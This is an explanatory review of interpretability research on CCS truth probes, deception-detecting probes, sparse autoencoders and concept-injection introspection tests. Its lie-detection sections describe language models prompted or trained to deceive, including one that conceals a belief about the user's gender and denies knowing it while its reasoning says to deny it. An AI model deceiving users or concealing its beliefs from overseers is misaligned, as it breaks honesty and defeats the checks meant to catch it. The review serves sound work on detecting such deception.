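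The probes in the film review experiment did not find the truth. Farquhar and colleagues also warn against concluding that the probes found Alice's beliefs, because a probe could succeed just by detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer.

Burns had argued that a model would represent only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs can be internally consistent.

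### How much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs

The principal component method does not use logical consistency, yet its accuracy was within about one percentage point of that of CCS. Both methods use the same contrast pairs, in which the two texts are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, so the largest remaining difference between their activations often has to do with truth. Burns and colleagues reported the similar accuracy themselves and took it as a sign that truth is a prominent feature. It also means that the new loss, the main reason to expect CCS to find knowledge, contributed little to its accuracy.

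*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) added a baseline that the original paper lacked, a probe with random, untrained weights. Random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. One of the researchers behind CCS agreed in the comments that future work should include this baseline, but objected to Roger's description of the improvement over it as not huge. The objection is fair, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors, although the models found these datasets easy.

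Roger also trained a series of probes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Twenty of them had nearly the same accuracy, which he took to mean that a model has many truth-like features and that finding its beliefs among them might be hard. The CCS researcher replied that if true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different planes will separate them, so the twenty probes may all detect the same thing. The geometric argument seems right. When Roger removed only the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, accuracy dropped to about 50%. The CCS researcher saw this as evidence for a single truth-like feature, but another commenter showed that artificial data with two separate predictive dimensions gives the same result.

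Some of Roger's findings were plain corrections. The released code contained major bugs, and a prominent figure showed results on training data, which was not disclosed. On new data, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, the value a probe could get by outputting 0.4 for every input. The CCS researcher accepted the point about the figure and promised to fix it, but considered accuracy more important than the loss.

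Much of the CCS result survived scrutiny. Roger found that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each. So the probes had learned something that held across datasets, and the activations contain usable information about which answers are correct. Roger and the CCS researcher agreed that nobody knew whether this information amounts to a belief.

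### Negated sentences and uneven data

A probe may track truth only in the kind of text it was trained on. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier probe trained on labelled statements. Depending on the layer, it correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of their negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Even after they added the original scientific statements and some negated statements on another subject to the training data, accuracy on the negated versions reached only 53% to 60%. The probe may have responded to familiar associations, such as the one between the earth and its orbit, and largely ignored the "doesn't".

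Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on pairs of a sentence and its negation. The loss was low, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers they examined, the probe's average output was at least 0.97 for sentences without a negation and less than 0.04 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect the negation. Subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this, and they accept that a better correction might do so. Their pairs also differed from the original ones, and their model was of a type on which CCS had already done poorly. The result is a failure to generalise and doesn't contradict the original figures.

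Their conceptual objection is that a probe can extract accurate answers from activations that the model uses differently. This would apply even to a much better probe. Similarly, you could forecast share prices accurately by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. Your forecasts would depend entirely on what he told you, but they would not be his beliefs.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail when the training set isn't balanced between the two answers. All the original training sets were balanced, which requires knowing the answers, so the method had relied on labels indirectly.

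Researchers have tried to repair CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features before training, and Schouten and Bloem (2025) replaced the search with an exact mathematical solution that performs about as well. But in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, found that neither CCS nor any other method they tested worked reliably under more realistic conditions. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning. Unsupervised methods did poorly at spotting malicious computer commands even with balanced data, partly because of features such as text length. Many methods were also at least as confident about political value judgements as about arithmetic.

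According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, failures of unsupervised elicitation methods could go unnoticed because people would use them precisely where they have no correct answers to check the results against.

### Probes trained on examples of deception

A simpler approach is to train a probe on labelled examples of honest and deceptive responses. These probes take little compute to run and are the main alternative to sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on responses to contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them on other kinds of deception. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), they reported an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

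Such a probe also needs a threshold before it can be used as an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving re-ran the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and, in *Did you lie?* (2026), reported a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses. The correction does not change the probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks responses and does not depend on the threshold.

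Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the model's answer probabilities, and a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning. When they used prompts to make 31 open models lie, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. This is encouraging, because earlier work had suggested that probes might do worse on them.

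They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy on the trained liars |
|---|---|
| The two earlier methods (a deception probe and the answer-probability classifier) | 0.50 and 0.52 |
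| New probe, trained on replies to a follow-up question about lying | 0.65 |
| Language model that reads the written reasoning | 0.82 |

The first three had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies from the same base models. The 0.82 for reading the reasoning is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning includes the hidden belief. All 13 models are versions of only two base models.

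A single probe may not suit every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that one improved general-purpose probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound, because they chose the probes after seeing the results. The instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

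Some reported scores are below chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an AUROC of 0.374 for prompted deception, and an average of 0.376 for four models after further training that did not target the probe. A score near zero would mean that a probe still separates truth from falsehood but labels them the wrong way round. The reversal can happen if the probe's training examples contain only honest answers. The true answer is then always the one the model is about to give, so the probe may learn to detect the model's choice and therefore label its lies as true.

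*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that, in a controlled task, probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero on deceptive answers, while probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The activations still contained the truth, even in a model that had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded it. An apparent difference between rewarded and instructed deception did not reproduce on other model families.

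### The shortage of confirmed lies

To test a lie detector, researchers need responses they know are lies. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. By this definition, a model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying, since it may have come to believe the claim or may produce it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. A probe that finds nothing in such a model has not necessarily failed, because the model may not have been lying.

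Their own models offer better evidence. One was trained to believe that the user is a woman, and it uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender, but its reasoning states that it does know and should deny it.

Tests that prompt models to lie avoid some of this difficulty. In Liars' Bench, a dataset that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses to train probes, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gets something wrong that it otherwise gets right. This shows the model knew the right answer, but a model that follows an instruction to lie may differ internally from one that deceives for its own ends. Cooney and colleagues also note that a role-playing prompt may make a model sincerely believe the falsehood.

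Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help as one auditing tool among several. Better test sets won't fully solve the problem. Showing that a model secretly holds a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies they already know how to expose in at least some setting. The tests don't include the highly capable, deliberately deceptive models that worry researchers most.

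## Sparse autoencoders against simple and random baselines

A probe detects one concept, which a researcher has to choose in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find all of a model's concepts at once, without labels. They became popular in interpretability research in 2023 and 2024. Since then, researchers have compared them with simpler methods on the same tasks, and with SAEs that are partly random.

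### How SAEs work and what researchers claimed

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at activations one by one explains little. According to a common hypothesis, a model has more concepts than activations. It represents each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across many activations, and combines only a few directions at a time. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of which are zero. Its decoder gives each feature a direction d and adds up the active ones to rebuild x:

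x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

A layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 2,304 activations. A typical SAE for it has 73,728 features, of which perhaps 160 are active at a time. In the original design, training minimises the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises active features. Some later designs limit the number of active features instead. TopK, for example, keeps only the k strongest.

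An SAE can reach a low loss without finding the right features. Suppose x = (2, 1), and all directions have length 1. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild x with strengths 2 and 1, for a penalty of 3λ. A single feature with direction (0.89, 0.45) can rebuild it with strength 2.24, for a penalty of 2.24λ. The single feature is correct if the model represents this combination as one concept. But if the model represents two separate concepts that often occur together, the single feature wrongly merges them and still has the lower loss.

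In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on small language models. They reported features that each represented one recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences or legal terms. By 2024, researchers had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Fixing a feature at a high strength could change what a model wrote about. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually give a complete and accurate account of what happens inside a model. AI companies have since reported SAE results in system cards.

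### Simple methods on the same tasks

If SAE features match a model's concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. For each task, the paper compared five standard baseline classifiers trained directly on the activations with a probe trained on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes.

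Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on a validation set, and then uses it on new data, to test whether adding SAE probes to the options improves results. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. SAE probes still brought no meaningful average improvement when the researchers made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples or by making one class rare. They also did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

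One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature, automatically described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English texts but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The description was misleading because the feature responded to the English phrase rather than to the idea of a living room.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have that study's dataset, but they showed how a weak baseline could produce such a result. When the SAE probes could use every word of a text and the baseline only the last one, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the baseline could also use every word, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. These rates match one, nine and four wins in 46 tasks, although the paper mentions 60.

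In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in user prompts. They trained probes on prompts that included some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a harmful text contains. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

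A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some information about harmful intent before anyone chose features.

The team decided to put less effort into basic SAE research "for the moment", though it kept SAEs as a tool. It called the probing results disheartening but not enough to justify the decision alone. It also considered other groups' negative results and the shortage of convincing successes. The team had built Gemma Scope, so it had little reason to want this outcome. But the papers are not fully independent evidence. Two of the team's researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on Kantamneni and colleagues' study of 113 tasks, and both projects mainly used Gemma Scope SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues did repeat their core results on a Llama model with SAEs from another group.

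*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from a Stanford-led team, reached similar conclusions about steering, though it also used Gemma Scope. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automatic descriptions of SAE features. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and each method was tested on telling them apart. The steering methods were then tested on getting a Gemma 2 model to work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

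| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
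| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Bad feature descriptions explain most of the SAEs' poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That only matches counting words, which needs no access to the model. Choosing features better did not improve steering. But other methods that add a fixed direction to the activations also steered badly, except for a new one introduced in the paper, which scored 0.543. The poor steering result is therefore only partly specific to SAEs, since it also reflects a weakness of this family of methods.

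### Tests with random weights

A feature can look meaningful without reflecting anything the model has learned. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's decision, had already raised this problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing a trained model's weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. Since the weights contain everything the model has learned, a map that hardly changes can't be explaining what it learned. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so a map based on the gradient must change with the weights. A second test compares the model's maps with those from a model trained on shuffled labels.

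The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced saliency maps that depended on neither the model's weights nor its training data. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight randomisation test depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. A failed randomisation test may therefore reflect the choice of test images as well as a flaw in the method.

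In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Automated scores for how interpretable the features are did not separate these SAEs from SAEs for trained models. A likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about the words in its input, so an SAE can still find features for particular words or topics. A high score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, although SAEs may still do so in trained models. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title fits the evidence better because the result shows a problem with the scores rather than with SAEs.

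### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data with known true directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each data point. They then trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 features and the correct number of active ones, information that nobody has about a real model. They counted a true direction as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

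When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. The other three designs recovered almost none (3 of 3,200 in one case), yet explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, largely the most common ones. SAEs with equal reconstruction scores therefore differed greatly in how many true features they had found.

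Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues made parts of the SAE random and checked whether its scores dropped. One version has a decoder with fixed random directions, and another has a fixed random encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions start out random and can change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The table shows results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B. For probing with a single feature, 0.5 is chance. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

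| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

To measure interpretability, one language model described a feature based on the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper reports both). Random guessing would score 0.5.

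According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these are the best results from different baselines, none of which matched the trained SAE on every measure. The 0.69 comes from the SAE with a random decoder, which did much worse at editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen baseline, which did worse at probing. In the paper's significance tests across three layers of two models, the trained SAE was better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, though each version was run only three times. When probes could use five features, the trained SAE scored 0.849 and the best baseline 0.797.

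The editing scores average how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On the other two layers, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the random versions came close to them because no SAE had much effect.

### How much can a soft-frozen SAE learn?

The soft-frozen SAE produced the closest matches, so the interpretation of the result depends largely on whether that SAE counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the soft-frozen SAE does well by combining nearly random directions with very small adjustments.

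The adjustments are not that small, though. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. At that limit, it is

0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × new direction

and training can choose any new direction at right angles to the start. The result can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a great deal of learning. The calculation rules out an almost exact match with a true feature, but not a useful approximation.

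When the SAE's directions were fixed at the same kind of random start, it explained 43% of the variance and scored 0.562 for editing. When the directions could turn by up to 18 degrees, these figures rose to 69% and 0.681. This improvement shows that even small turns matter, although Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little performance drops when they tighten the limit from 37 degrees to 18.

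The encoder is a bigger problem for the interpretability result. The interpretability score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder trains freely. It can learn to detect "expressions of kindness" whatever direction the decoder assigns to that feature. The SAE with a random encoder is the proper baseline, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, which is surprisingly high for random features but far from matching the fully trained SAE.

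Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. The evidence supports this narrower claim. A paper that reports a probing score of 0.72 should also report that an SAE with a random encoder gets 0.64. But the claim also undermines one of their inferences. They found that random versions of TopK nearly matched the trained version on real activations, and concluded that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real models. If the scores don't distinguish good features from random ones, TopK might be finding true features in real models without scoring higher than the random versions.

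### Which benchmarks can rank SAEs?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which he helped create. He ran each measure repeatedly on the same SAE, tracked its scores through training, and, where possible, compared them with the ground truth on synthetic data.

Two of the six measures failed. Both delete features and measure the effect on a probe, and at some settings they scored SAEs lower the longer they had trained. One ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Developers who used these measures to choose between designs may have picked the worse one.

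Probing with a few features did better. Its scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. This is compatible with the results for random SAEs, because a measure can rank very different SAEs roughly correctly and still show only a small gap between a trained SAE and a partly random one. The most reliable version uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled to criticise SAEs. Chanin could not check the interpretability and editing measures against the truth, because those measures need real language.

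Even the good measures were poor at detecting small differences. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measure only reconstruction. Chanin also cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two training runs of the same SAE with different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. A claim that a model has a particular feature may therefore fail to reproduce even with the same data and design.

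### Was probing a fair test?

Sam Marks, who had worked on one of the more successful applications of SAEs, argued in a comment on the Google DeepMind post that probing was a poor test of them. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs.

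Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool when clean labelled data exists, while an SAE loses some information. The model's concept of harm might also differ slightly from the one used to label the data. A feature that matched the model's concept would then be a worse classifier but reveal more about the model. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

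One of the post's authors replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that such a clear gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concept. He added that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them should not be so hard to find. Marks's argument weakens the inference from poor probing results to poor features, but for detecting harmful prompts, a linear probe still works better and takes less compute.

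Marks prefers tasks in which a person reads the features and acts on them. In his example, a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions also relied on their gender. People could look through the features it used and remove those related to gender without any data labelled by gender, which an ordinary probe cannot do. But deleting gendered words from the texts later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, though he still expects the approach to be useful where no such shortcut exists.

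SAEs may also help researchers notice things they were not looking for. Smith and colleagues used them to find that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They fixed this before comparing the probes, which may have helped the linear probe, since it could otherwise have learned to rely on the formatting. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find that AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than human ones. They also found this difference with logistic regression once they knew to try it.

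In another dataset, an SAE feature revealed that some sentences labelled grammatical were not. Logistic regression could also find such sentences, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on examples with wrong labels. The SAE was trained without the labels, so it could not have learned their errors. This is an advantage of unsupervised methods, although the evidence comes from one feature on one dataset.

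These results are useful, but they support a more modest view of SAEs than the original one. One participant in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which find structure in data without revealing its true categories, and Marks largely agreed. Marks had never thought interpretability needed a complete and exact account of a model to be useful, but he accepted that people who thought it did had good reason to be disappointed.

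In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen reported more favourable evidence on steering. They suspected that *AxBench* had judged SAEs by bad descriptions of their features. They relabelled features by matching them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, but below prompting. Even features selected only by how well their activity matched the tags, without checking their effect on the model's output, usually steered the model towards the labelled topic.

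The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. *AxBench* sampled its concepts at random, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so their result shows that an SAE contains some good features, not that it has one for whatever concept a user needs. The new labels were also simpler. Prompting improved with them too, and LoRA might have as well, but its score came from the original concepts. Simpler labels do not fully explain the SAEs' improvement, because SAEs also mostly closed the gap with prompting in how well they included the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend feature steering for practical use because it damages the model's output, but they think researchers can use it to check whether a feature's label is right.

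## Introspection in language models, tried on other models

Probes and sparse autoencoders depend on people to interpret a model's activations from the outside. If a model could describe its own activations accurately, developers could ask it instead. Models readily talk about their thoughts, but they learned from text in which people do the same, so this talk is weak evidence that they can introspect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced a test that is harder to pass by imitation. The experimenter puts a known "thought" into the model's activations and checks whether the model reports it. Other researchers have since tried versions of this test on open models, and their results seem to contradict each other.

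### Injecting a thought

Lindsey's method is called concept injection. To get a direction for a concept such as bread, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words:

concept vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it and would do so in half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. While the model read this question and wrote its answer, he changed the activations in one layer:

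new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

The text is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't find the answer by reading the prompt.

A second Claude model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the right concept, and stayed coherent. The order matters because a model injected with "bread" may start talking about bread and then infer from its own words that something is wrong. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm.

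Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, it raised no false alarms in 100 trials. The 20% is the highest rate found in a search over many settings, so a typical setting would give less, and Lindsey himself calls the ability highly unreliable. But the search can't easily explain the gap between a 20% success rate and zero false alarms.

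Lindsey also tested some more mundane explanations. Injection did not make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". To test whether the model was claiming detections just so it could mention the word, Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

### The follow-ups

The follow-ups differed from Lindsey's study in much more than the model they tested. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into an earlier part of the conversation and stopped the injection before asking about them. They measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes", which can reveal a change too small to show up in written answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, kept Lindsey's prompt but counted detecting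 an injection separately from naming the concept. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of the model responsible. An independent researcher applied all four of Lindsey's criteria to Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available Llama model.

| Study | Model | Trials | What counted | Rate with injection | False alarms |
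|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 concepts, 100 controls | All four criteria | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9 concepts, 10 versions of each vector | Probability of "yes" | 0.3%, or 39.9% with a supporting document | 0.2%, or 0.8% with the document |
| Independent researcher | Llama 3.1 405B | 2 concepts, 400 injections, 80 controls | All four criteria | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
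| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 821 concepts, 26,272 injections, 50 controls | Claimed detection, among coherent answers | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 821 concepts, 61,575 injections, 30 controls | Claimed detection, among coherent answers | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 500 concepts | Claimed detection | 10.8%, or 63.8% with refusals suppressed | 0%, or 7.3% with refusals suppressed |

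The rates in the table are not comparable because they measure four different things. In every study except the null result, however, injection changed what the model reported, or was about to report, under at least some conditions.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B normally denied that anything had been injected. But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read predictions from its intermediate layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply before the output. Macar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma, which reported far more injections after they removed the direction in its activations that produces refusals. Training a model to refuse may also teach it to deny having internal states, which would hide some of what it can detect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the late drop but did not test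 it.

### One Llama model, two results

The sharpest contradiction is between the two studies of Llama 3.1 405B, and differences in scoring explain part of it. Lederman and Mahowald's 31.7% includes answers that name the wrong concept or no concept. Only 12.9% named the right one, even though they told their judge to be very lenient, so that "weather" would count for "lightning". They also excluded incoherent answers, which the independent researcher counted as failures.

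The choice of layer probably matters more. The independent researcher injected at layer 84 of 126, in line with Lindsey's best layer in Claude, and later tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best result at layer 30, and detection fell to 4.3% by layer 70 and correct naming to 0.7% at layer 80. Even the 4.3% might be noise, since a true false alarm rate of up to 7% is compatible with seeing no false alarms in 50 control trials. So the null result comes from a part of the model where the larger study also found very little.

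The null result still shows that Llama doesn't behave like Claude Opus 4.1 at a similar depth. Each combination of concept, strength and prompt had 20 trials, and a model with a 20% success rate would fail all 20 only about 1% of the time. At low strengths, Llama wrote coherent answers that didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of gibberish. Claude had a range of strengths in between where it could name the concept and stay coherent.

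But the test used a compressed version of Llama and only two concepts, and some concepts are much easier to detect than others. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found an average detection rate of 66% for the easiest 242 of their 500 concepts and 9% for the rest. The independent researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from the way Anthropic trains Claude. That may be true of the full 20% result, but it is less convincing for detection alone, which seems to work in Llama at a layer the test skipped.

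### The same model under different prompts

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts on the 32B Qwen model, and its accuracy at telling injected from normal conversations ranged from 50.1% (chance) to 84.0%. The supporting document in the table explains how a model could have access to its earlier states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. When the prompt used Lindsey's description of the experiment, adding this document raised Qwen's accuracy more than adding any other text. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen was most accurate when asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, with meaningless filler text added. But that question is easier, because a model can answer it from the concept's ordinary effect on its processing without detecting any interference.

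Prompts may also explain a disagreement about Qwen2.5-72B. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, report that it almost never claimed an injection, so Lindsey's result did not carry over to it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found weak detection, with 55% accuracy, when they added no document to the prompt, but accuracy was 79% to 94% with each of the five documents they tried. A researcher who tried only the plain prompt would reasonably have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

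Macar and colleagues found more stable results in Gemma and Qwen3-235B. Three of their seven prompts, including one that falsely described injections as rare and instructed the model to be cautious, gave moderate detection and no false alarms in both models. But when they asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injection, detection fell and false alarms rose.

### What the models are detecting

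A model can pass a yes-or-no test for detecting injected thoughts just because injection makes it more likely to say "yes" to any question. In Llama 3.1 8B, this explains the whole effect. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 settings, injection pushed both kinds of question towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount (r = 0.999).

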